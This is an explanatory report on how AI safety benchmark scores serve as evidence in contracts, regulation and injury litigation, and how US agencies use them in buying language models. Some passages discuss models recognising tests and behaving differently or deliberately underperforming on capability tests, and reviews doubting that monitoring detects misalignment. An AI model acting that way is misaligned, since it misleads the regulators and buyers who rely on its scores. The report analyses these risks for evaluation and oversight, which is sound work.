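# Legal and procurement reliance on AI benchmark scores as evidence of safety

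## How a test score becomes legal evidence of safety

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models or systems. Benchmarks began as a way to track ability. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) describes how a research community would share a dataset and a metric, and count the highest-scoring model as the state of the art. Safety benchmarks use the same method to test for harmful outputs, dangerous capabilities or how well safeguards work, and their results reach people outside research. A purchasing officer, regulator or judge may have to decide whether an AI system is safe enough, usually without the means to examine it, and a published percentage appears to answer that question.

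A benchmark score has legal force only when a contract, a statute or a court attaches a consequence to it. Most AI rules don't name a test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for small language models, notes that the EU AI Act, China's Interim Measures for generative AI and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mandate no specific benchmark. The developer whose product is being assessed therefore often chooses the test.

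### From prompts to a score

In an invented example, a developer writes 300 harmful requests, such as one for help poisoning a relative, and gives each to its chatbot. A grader reads each response and marks whether it is a refusal. The chatbot refuses 291 of the 300 requests, so its score is 97%. A buyer or regulator may also set a pass mark, the minimum score a product needs to pass. This chatbot would pass if the mark were 95% but fail if it were 98%.

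The grader is now often another language model, which follows a rubric describing what a response must contain to earn each mark. Suppose the developer uses two such judges and they disagree about six of the 291 refusals, because the chatbot declined but then gave part of the answer. The same responses score 97% if one favourable verdict is enough, 96% if the developer averages the two judges, and 95% if both must agree. This is one reason the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' AI testing bodies, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

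HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, combines scores from five datasets into one average. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines how the leaderboard scores one of them, HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. Two language models grade every response on a five-point rubric, and the leaderboard averages their marks. When Stewart and colleagues counted only unanimous perfect marks as passes, the models on the leaderboard passed 67% of HarmBench items on average, compared with 92% to 94% on three of the other datasets. The overall average therefore combines a test that many models partly fail with tests that nearly all of them pass.

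A pass mark need not be a fixed number either. MLCommons, an industry association, runs the AILuminate benchmark. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* sets out five grades, most of which depend on a comparison with a reference system. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Very Good" means fewer than half as many. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, with violations in less than 0.1% of responses. The invented chatbot, with violations in 3% of its responses, would earn "Very Good" against a reference that violates in 8% but only "Fair" against one that violates in 1.5%.

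Severity mostly drops out along the way. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail proportions, while only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm. The nine failures in the example could be nine rude jokes or nine workable poisons, and the score would be 97% in both cases. (How far any such score holds outside the test, its external validity, is a separate problem.)

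Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a model, its tests and its known risks. Independent evaluators such as MLCommons also run tests, but MLCommons lists some systems whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked it to leave out their results. Governments have begun testing too. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to the business news outlet PYMNTS (*NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data*). Guidance for all three groups is still new and voluntary. NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) as a first draft for comment. It wrote the draft for the technical staff who run evaluations, but expects better reports to inform procurement as well.

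### The legal terms

A regulation is a rule that a public authority makes and can enforce. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026), a survey of how American courts have handled standards, describes a standard as an agreed way of doing something. A voluntary standard binds nobody at first, but a law can make it compulsory, and a contract, an insurer or a public buyer can make it nearly so.

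Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before its maker sells it. The NIST primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) divides the procedure into stages. Someone gathers evidence through a test, inspection or audit, then someone decides whether the evidence is enough, and finally someone issues an attestation, a formal statement that the product meets the requirements. Under the international definition the primer uses, testing does not include attestation, so a benchmark score is only information until someone signs a statement based on it. A statement signed by the supplier is called a supplier's declaration of conformity, and one signed by an independent body is called a certification.

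Someone hurt by a product may sue for negligence or under strict liability. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so the court looks at what the developer did. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2008), the injured person must show that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect was the proximate cause of the injury, meaning that the two were closely enough connected. For AI, the relevant defect will usually be a design defect, a fault shared by every unit that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *What Is a Design Defect?* (2025) gives the two main ways to prove one, which are comparing the product with what an ordinary consumer would expect and weighing the design's risks against its benefits. The second is much like asking whether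 the designer was reasonable, and Cupp and Polage's *The Rhetoric of Strict Products Liability Versus Negligence* notes that courts and commentators increasingly doubt whether negligence and strict liability really differ in design cases.

A presumption relieves one side of having to prove a point. If it is rebuttable, the court must draw the stated conclusion unless the other side brings enough evidence against it. The presumption of conformity in EU product law depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the European Commission has requested. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a product that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A safe harbour directly shields a party from liability or enforcement if the party meets stated conditions.

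### What the law does with a score

The simplest use of a benchmark score is as a condition of purchase. A public agency might refuse any chatbot that scores below 95%, or award points in a tender for higher scores. If the agency relies on a score that is wrong, it gets a worse system than it paid for, and the contract determines whether it can reject the system or claim damages. Members of the public who use the chatbot are exposed to its mistakes but are not parties to that contract. Buyers may soon see even less of the underlying test, because MLCommons (2026) has announced a risk label that would condense benchmark results for non-specialists making procurement decisions.

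A regulator can also make a score a condition of sale, so that the public relies on the regulator's use of the score. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) considers a comparison with mandatory crash tests for cars but rejects it, arguing that AI models repeatedly succeed at benchmarks without having truly solved the underlying tasks. An inflated score can put a dangerous product on the market with official approval, and the authority may later have to order its removal. A score that is too low can keep a safe product off the market, but this error attracts less notice because the excluded product injures nobody.

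Scores may also determine which duties a developer has. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes regulators' growing reliance on capability results to sort systems into risk categories, and the EU AI Act places extra duties on one such category, general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. Because a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities brings obligations, the developer has a reason to want a low score rather than a high one, and can benefit from a half-hearted test. The International Network warns that evaluators who make no proper effort to draw out a model's abilities risk underestimating them. If that happens, the regulator relies on a score that is too low, and the extra duties are not applied to a model that should carry them.

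Legislatures sometimes go further and protect products that meet a standard. The developer then relies on the score as a defence, and the court must give it the weight the statute prescribes. If the score wrongly suggests that the product is safe, the injured person bears the consequences. Under a full safe harbour, that person may recover nothing, even if the test never covered the hazard that caused the injury. Under a rebuttable presumption, they must find and pay for the evidence to rebut it. A related doctrine, pre-emption, lets federal law displace state law, including injury claims. Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI firms want standards partly for this kind of protection, and they warn that statutory standards rarely provide it unless the legislature has specifically said so.

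Without such a statute, a score is one piece of evidence among others in an injury case. Lawyers call it compliance evidence when a defendant offers it to show that the product met a regulation, standard or industry test. In the cases that Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, compliance was almost never conclusive. Claimants can use scores too. The nine failures in the invented test might help prove that the developer knew its chatbot could assist a poisoner, and a rival's score of 99.7% might help prove that a safer design was feasible. The judge and jury rely on the score, generally through expert witnesses, so the other side can try to show that the prompts were too easy or the grader too lenient. The wrong party may win if the other side fails to expose a bad score.

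Finally, a developer may be liable for how it advertises a score. If it advertises a chatbot as "97% safe" and customers rely on that, they may have claims for misrepresentation or breach of warranty. A consumer protection agency may act against deceptive advertising, and a government that paid because of a false score may try to recover its money. Even a correctly calculated score can mislead, for example if the developer tested the chatbot with a filter that blocks harmful output, then sold it without the filter. For this reason, AILuminate grades bare models separately from complete systems, and MLCommons tells readers to consider the grade for the configuration they use.

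### Testing the product and auditing the developer

Much of what companies offer as proof of AI safety is not a test of an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private auditors have certified companies against it, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A certificate is evidence that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis observes that it does not guarantee that Claude cannot be misused or that Gemini is free from bias. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, notes that the standard does not specify the measurements that would show a model to be within acceptable risk.

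A benchmark with a pass mark is closer to what Carnahan and Phelps call a performance standard, such as a requirement that a water pipe withstand a given pressure, whatever it is made of. Such a standard is still limited by what it covers. In another of their examples, a standard for the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, because it leaves out the heating element.

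A company can have one kind of evidence without the other. It might hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even though its chatbot refuses only 150 of the 300 harmful requests, provided that it recorded the result and followed its own procedure for dealing with it. Another company's chatbot might score 97% even though the company has no written procedures.

In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard designed to help companies comply with the AI Act. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will have a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40, this presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so documenting quality controls well should not create a presumption that the system is accurate or robust.

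In American injury cases, evidence matches claims less closely. Process standards fit negligence most naturally because both concern conduct, while product tests bear more directly on whether a design is defective. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI litigation to involve both, along with operating practices (monitoring, age checks) and rules on marketing. They add that courts are more comfortable with standards that resemble settled engineering practice, whereas much AI testing is still reported in system cards and similar company documents. If a developer answers a design-defect claim with a management certificate, its evidence is mainly about its conduct rather than the design. Similarly, a test score of 97% does little to answer a complaint that the company ignored reports of harm after release.

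## What a benchmark score can show about safety in use

The invented chatbot's 97% score summarises how a grader marked 300 responses. Anyone who concludes from it that the chatbot will rarely hurt people is making five further assumptions, any of which could be false without changing the score. They are assuming that the test requests cover the dangers that matter, that the grader can recognise harm, that the chatbot would do as well on requests outside the test, that the product on sale behaves like the tested model, and that failures of this kind are the ones that injure people.

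### What the items cover

All 300 requests in the example ask for help with harming someone, so the score can't show whether the chatbot gets drug doses wrong, leaks personal data or encourages a suicidal user. Testing one hazard is fine if readers know which one, but many benchmark developers don't tell them. In their January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found only 72 whose developers specified what the benchmark leaves out.

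The same review sorted the benchmarks by how well researchers already understood the risk. It found that 170 of the 210 (81%) test for known dangers with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Another 33 test for new forms of a danger that researchers already anticipate, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one gets through. Five cover problems documented in other branches of machine learning, such as the loss of accuracy when a model is given data unlike its training data. Only two test for dangers that nobody had foreseen. A product could therefore pass nearly every available test and then fail in a way that none of them covers. Known dangers are still a reasonable place to start, since nobody can write a prompt for a hazard they haven't thought of.

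Safety benchmarks can omit risks that the law already covers. AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine as a case study, takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its developers compared three earlier benchmarks with that list, and the most comprehensive covered 71% of the detailed categories. The gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups.

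The items must also be new to the model. Contamination occurs when test items get into a model's training data. This can happen without cheating, because people post benchmark prompts online and developers later train on those pages. A chatbot might then have learned to refuse those 300 requests while still answering reworded versions. Fixed test sets are especially vulnerable, and 89% of the benchmarks in the review use them. PYMNTS reports that NIST's new testing programme keeps its datasets away from developers for this reason. But secrecy also prevents a buyer or an injured claimant from checking whether the items were relevant or too easy, unless the tester agrees to disclose them or a court orders it.

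### Agreeing on what counts as harm

Even specialists find some harms hard to grade. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, quotes a developer working on mental health who found that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. The developer held training sessions with long group discussions to bring their ratings closer together.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports how often 19 outside experts, in fields such as psychology and communication, agreed on whether simulated conversations passed or failed on 18 measures. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the measure. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. On the measure with the least agreement,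 much of a chatbot's score would depend on which experts graded it.

Refusals are easier to judge. AIR 2024 uses a language model as its grader, and its developers reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 against human graders, which is high for a statistic that also corrects for chance. But agreement only shows that graders apply a rubric in the same way. If the rubric counts any response that opens with an apology as a refusal, two graders can agree perfectly and still both record a refusal when a chatbot apologises and then provides what it was asked for. One participant in *Between Rigor and Reality* calls reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity.

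### Zero failures in 300 trials

Suppose the developer improves the chatbot and it now refuses all 300 requests, with no dispute about the grading. This result is evidence that the failure rate is low, not that it is zero or practically zero.

Let p be the true failure rate on requests of this kind. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

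(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). The result is therefore compatible with one failure in every 100 requests, or about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. The true number may be far lower, but 300 trials cannot show that it is. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and to lower it to one in a million, about 3 million.

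This bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the items resemble real use, and real test sets often don't meet these conditions. If the developer wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, the test may contain little more information than 30 trials, which would give an upper bound of nearly 10% even with no failures. If one employee wrote all the items in tidy English, and the public writes in slang, in other languages and over many messages, the 1% bound doesn't apply to the public's requests. Adding another 3,000 items by the same employee would lower the calculated bound without making it more relevant.

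Benchmark developers seldom present their results this way. Yu and colleagues found that the developers of 94% of the benchmarks in their sample acknowledged uncertainty, but typically with a disclaimer. AIR 2024, for example, reports a refusal rate of 89% with no confidence interval. The review recommends calling such a figure an observed frequency instead of a probability, because readers are likely to take "probability" as a forecast.

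### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), formally separates two quantities that tend to get confused when a score is given as a single percentage. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions, of which the benchmark contains only some.

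The original 97% is more uncertain as an estimate of generalised accuracy than as a statement of benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns only the 300 requests, so the main remaining doubt is whether the chatbot would respond differently if someone ran the same test again. An estimate of generalised accuracy also depends on which 300 requests the developer happened to write. A conventional 95% interval for 291 successes in 300 independent trials runs from roughly 94% to 98.5%, so a developer who advertises "97.0%" is claiming more precision than the test provides.

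Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can treat each question as a draw from a larger pool. The method also estimates each item's difficulty and divides the variation in results among its sources. An evaluator could use this to tell whether a 97% score came from 300 moderately hard requests or from 250 trivial ones and 50 hard ones, which would be a different sort of evidence. NIST lists procurers among those for whom the work is relevant.

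For legal purposes, the important word in the definition is "similar", because generalised accuracy extends a result only to the population that the items represent. An agency that asks for generalised accuracy on harmful requests in a tender would get a less misleading number than one that asks for a raw score, but that number would still not measure safety in, for instance, conversations with distressed teenagers. Somebody has to argue separately that the test population matches the agency's intended users, and no statistical model can establish that.

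### One answer and many

Most benchmark scores also average over single attempts, which can hide how erratic a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the prompts in families of four close variants and compared ordinary accuracy on one attempt with a stricter measure, which requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and across the variants.

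The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. These models were able to do the tasks, since all five solved every family when any success in four attempts counted. Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

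These figures don't measure the error rate in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the set leans towards known weak spots, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The set isn't a safety test either, but its comparison between two ways of scoring the same models is still relevant to safety benchmarks that grade one response per prompt, because they have the same blind spot.

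The blind spot may be worse for refusals, because someone whose request is refused can ask again and needs to succeed only once. A developer could truthfully report that a chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests, but if each attempt were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting the harmful answer.

Long conversations raise a related difficulty. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 (68%) test isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response. In a longer conversation, the user can build up a fictional setting, get the model to agree to small steps, or return to a subject day after day, and each response depends on what came before. The failure rate for single messages is therefore not enough to calculate the failure rate for a 40-message conversation, because the fortieth message may be much more dangerous than the first. Claimants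 have raised this objection to OpenAI's self-harm scores for GPT-4o.

This is a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a score measures what its name suggests. Yu and colleagues cite recent work, including a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, finding that benchmark developers often fail to connect what they claim to measure with what their metrics capture. "Safety" is an especially loose label. Only 79 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu's sample explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, external regulation or social standard. Two products with high "safety" scores may have passed tests with almost nothing in common.

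### The model in the test and the product on sale

A chatbot usually combines a model with a system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before the user's message), filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps a monitoring team that can suspend accounts. Testers often deliberately remove some of these additions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard for cybersecurity evaluations to run models without the safeguards that released models have.

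A benchmark score can make a product look safer or less safe than it is if the system tested differs from the one sold. A test of a bare model's hacking ability may overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the finished product. A test run with a filter that the seller has since removed may understate it.

Updates can also make the product in use differ from the one that was tested. A developer can replace a model, adjust its filters or rewrite its system prompt without changing the product's name. Yu and colleagues warn that even minor changes to a prompt may substantially affect safety judgements. They recommend that evaluators record the exact access point, the date, the settings, the system prompt and a checksum, which is a short code that shows whether a model's files have changed. Without such a record, it may be impossible to establish in a lawsuit years later whether the version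 that injured someone was the one the developer tested. An agency that buys a product in September based on a score from March faces the same uncertainty.

### Models that recognise a test

Current models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This undermines the usual assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. If a model refuses harmful requests because the prompts look like test items, its score describes only its behaviour in tests. For the same reason, a model might perform below its real ability on tests of dangerous capabilities. Longer tests don't solve either problem, since 3,000 artificial-looking prompts are no harder to recognise than 300.

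Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent, and its models' hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes. The report still argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

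That last doubt is damaging because a reassuring result is informative only to the extent that a dangerous model would have produced a different one. Suppose that 99% of safe models would pass an assessment, and that 90% of dangerous models would too. An observer who initially saw a 10% chance that the model was dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 9% after a pass. These numbers are invented, and METR did not put a figure on its doubt. A court or regulator told that a model passed therefore needs to ask how often a dangerous model would have passed.

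Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions to the review and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's check. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone relying on the public version alone would have been more reassured than the reviewers were.

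In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that AI models would speed up AI research. This time Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Both reviews assessed long arguments that drew on many kinds of evidence, and a benchmark score offered without such an argument deserves less confidence than either of those arguments.

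### From failures to injuries

Even if the 3% failure rate holds in real use, the amount of harm depends on how often users make such requests, whether they act on the responses, and how bad the consequences are. If one message in 10,000 asks for help with harming someone, a million messages will contain about 100 such requests, and the chatbot will fail on about three. If one message in 1,000 does, it will fail on about 30. Yu and colleagues use estimates of real-world prevalence and find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

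They also propose treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, much as engineers design a structure to carry more than its expected load. That seems right when the requests in deployment resemble those in the test, since attackers are inventive and test sets are limited, but it goes too far as a rule for all use. Many safety benchmarks consist largely of harmful requests, whereas most people don't ask a chatbot for anything harmful, so the failure rate per message may be much lower in use than in the test. A litigant could misuse the benchmark figure to overstate or understate the risk.

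A lower score on a benchmark of harmful behavior doesn't necessarily mean proportionally less harm. If a developer halves its chatbot's score on a scale of toxic language, the harm to users doesn't necessarily fall by half, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm, and the remaining failures might be the worst ones.

Closing this gap requires evidence from outside the benchmark. NIST's ARIA programme combines model tests, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke misuse or failure) and field tests with human users in realistic settings, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Field tests can reveal effects that no one had thought to write a benchmark item for. However, NIST says in its report on the pilot that it is still developing ways to assess robustness across a wider range of contexts and to account for uncertainty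 in its measurements.

A developer with access to real conversations can also try to simulate deployment before release. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a study of this kind that OpenAI published in June 2026, based on about 1.3 million conversations. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the simulation predicted 30 cases of some behaviour per million messages, a typical real figure might be 20 or 45. Such an estimate is far closer to what a regulator wants to know than a score on 300 invented requests. The method could not measure behaviours rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages, and a large service could produce many serious incidents at lower rates. Buyers and claimants cannot repeat the exercise because they don't hold the conversations.

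### What benchmarks do well

Yu and colleagues conclude that current safety benchmarks do not justify claiming that a system is safe to deploy, though they accept that benchmarks are useful and have exposed real vulnerabilities. Both can be true because showing that a product has a fault takes much less evidence than showing that it has none.

Nine failures in 300 show that the chatbot, in the configuration tested, can help a poisoner. A critic may dispute the grading of a particular response, but the finding doesn't depend on whether the 300 items were a fair sample of anything, and it depends little on whether the model detected the test. The developer can also use the failures to decide what to investigate. Zero failures on the same test would not support an equally firm conclusion about the product's safety, for the reasons above.

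Benchmarks can also rank products consistently. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports unusually thorough checks of this, though for a test of teamwork, not safety. Held-back tasks ranked 24 entries in almost the same order as the public tasks (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order), and the two sets of scores differed by 2.7 points on average. Scores from repeat runs matched closely, with a correlation of at least 0.98. Individual tests were less consistent, and only 80% gave the same verdict in all three runs. An agency choosing between two chatbots could put some trust in averages this stable, but a lawyer trying to show that a chatbot fails on a particular prompt should run that prompt more than once.

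A benchmark is also quicker and easier to run than a field trial, which needs volunteers, supervision and weeks of work. A developer can put 300 prompts through a chatbot and an automated grader in an afternoon. Every bidder for a contract can take the same test under the same conditions, which is difficult to arrange with red teams because their results depend on who is attacking and for how long. A developer can also rerun a fixed test after each update to find out whether the chatbot now answers a request it refused last month.

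## How the United States government uses scores when it buys language models

When a US federal agency buys a large language model, it has to ask the seller for documents that often include benchmark scores. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal spending and management, set this requirement in December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memorandum sets out how agencies must carry out *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It covers any language model an agency procures, except in national security systems, where OMB encourages agencies to follow it but doesn't require them to. Agencies need not apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, though they should check those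 models themselves. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The order contains two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is truth-seeking, which means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A benchmark score alone could not prove that a developer broke this last rule, because it can show that a model's answers lean one way but not that the developer intended them to.

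### From solicitation to contract

Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about disability benefits. Its solicitation, the document that invites offers, must request at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
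- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Benchmark scores fall under the second item. OMB notes that such cards often summarise the training process, list risks and mitigations, and report evaluation scores, and that vendors seldom produce all three kinds. It does not specify which benchmarks a card must report, so a vendor whose card gave only a mathematics score would arguably have met the request.

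The agency may ask for more information, and OMB suggests that public-facing models could justify this. It can ask about system prompts, content filters, red-teaming for bias, and any training done outside the United States, as well as the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations. OMB's example of such an evaluation is testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. An evaluator might ask the chatbot for a speech in favour of a tax rise and then one against it, and check whether the two are equally thorough. The agency can also request benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy on ambiguous versus straightforward questions.

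OMB also advises that, "where practicable", agencies avoid compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). In practice, most agencies will have to test a model through an interface that the vendor controls.

When the agency writes the contract, it should label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The label is there to support termination for default if the agency identifies a violation and the vendor refuses to correct it, so one slanted answer should not be enough to end a contract. (Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.)

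OMB's M-26-04 names no benchmark and sets no minimum score, unlike Virginia's law on police face recognition, which includes a numerical minimum. An agency may still use vendors' disclosures to compare offers, as long as the solicitation lists the relevant evaluation factors. The benefits agency could therefore award points for accuracy or reject every bidder below a minimum it set itself.

### The Department of Energy's thresholds

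*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the acquisition letter that implements M-26-04 at the Department of Energy, took effect on 8 May. It directs contracting officers to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in solicitations and to require bidders to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. The letter gives no numbers, so officers must choose their own, and two offices buying similar chatbots could set different thresholds on different tests.

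Before the solicitation, the office that wants the system rates its impact as low, moderate or high. A high-impact system needs legal review, cybersecurity approval and written agreement from the department's chief AI officer before the department awards a contract. Every system must then undergo validation testing for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness before operational use. The letter does not specify who performs the validation.

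Its standard contract clause treats accuracy mainly as a promise about the contractor's conduct and neutrality as a promise about results. The contractor warrants that it used reasonably designed processes to promote factual outputs, including evaluation on appropriate benchmarks. A contractor that ran a suitable benchmark and got a mediocre result might well have kept that promise. The neutrality clause requires that the system's responses not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint unless the user asks for a particular perspective. The department could test this with prompt pairs and use the results to allege a breach, without proving what the developer intended.

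The contractor runs the bias tests and provides summary results on request. The clause describes the test suites in a single phrase as contractor-provided, government-approved and government-defined, so it is unclear who writes the questions. If the contractor chooses them, it can avoid subjects on which its model does badly.

The clause also requires the contractor to give advance notice of material changes likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety, and to verify compliance again at least annually unless the government specifies otherwise. If the department finds a material failure, it can demand a corrective plan, with more testing at the contractor's expense. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or pursue termination.

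The letter applies only where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. For now, it also excludes the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories.

### The Pentagon's order for objectivity benchmarks

The Pentagon came closer to making a benchmark score the deciding factor in a purchase. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion" within 90 days. The order, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, also calls for models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

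The deadline passed in April. As of December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published any objectivity benchmark, though it may have issued one internally. Outsiders therefore have no basis for saying what such a benchmark measures, how it would be graded or what score a vendor would need.

On 20 October, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition leaders a set of templates and a memorandum that made compliance with the White House directives mandatory. According to Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the templates help officials select transparency requirements, specify what documentation vendors must submit, and provide language for the final contract. Harper does not mention an objectivity score among them. One attachment repeats, almost word for word, OMB's statement that the information available will depend on how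 close the vendor is to the model's developer.

Defining objectivity may be part of the difficulty. R Street's page includes the objection that it is unclear what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targeting priorities. A benchmark can have an answer key for a missile's range, but the key for an adversary's intentions would often be an analyst's judgement, so a high score would mean that the model agreed with that analyst.

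According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the January memorandum also makes it a primary procurement criterion that vendors' latest models be in service within 30 days of public release. The same strategy calls for a "wartime approach" to removing obstacles, including those in test and evaluation. Deployment time is much easier to measure than objectivity, so an official who has a deployment deadline but no published benchmark for objectivity will find the deadline easier to enforce.

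A national security memorandum of June 2026 may eventually fill part of the gap that M-26-04 leaves for national security systems. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the Pentagon, the director of the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to develop a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance (grounds for confidence that a system will work as intended). The strategy is meant to establish baseline AI security practices, which are a separate subject from political bias. The order to write it does not itself give contracting officers a test to apply.

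### Bias, accuracy and injury

A chatbot could satisfy both of OMB's principles and still hurt someone. The benefits chatbot might explain the eligibility rules correctly and avoid taking political sides, yet respond dangerously to a claimant who writes that they want to die because the agency refused their claim. Neither prompt pairs about taxation nor a test of factual accuracy about benefits would show this danger. An accuracy test can reveal some safety problems, such as a wrong drug dose that could injure someone who relies on it, but only on the subjects it covers.

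M-26-04 offers limited help to an official worried about such injuries. The cards that agencies must request often describe risks and mitigations, and may report safety benchmarks, but the vendor decides what to include. OMB says agency requests for additional material under the memorandum should focus on actions directly relevant to the two principles. An official who wants results on self-harm conversations would do better to rely on the agency's other powers over procurement and risk.

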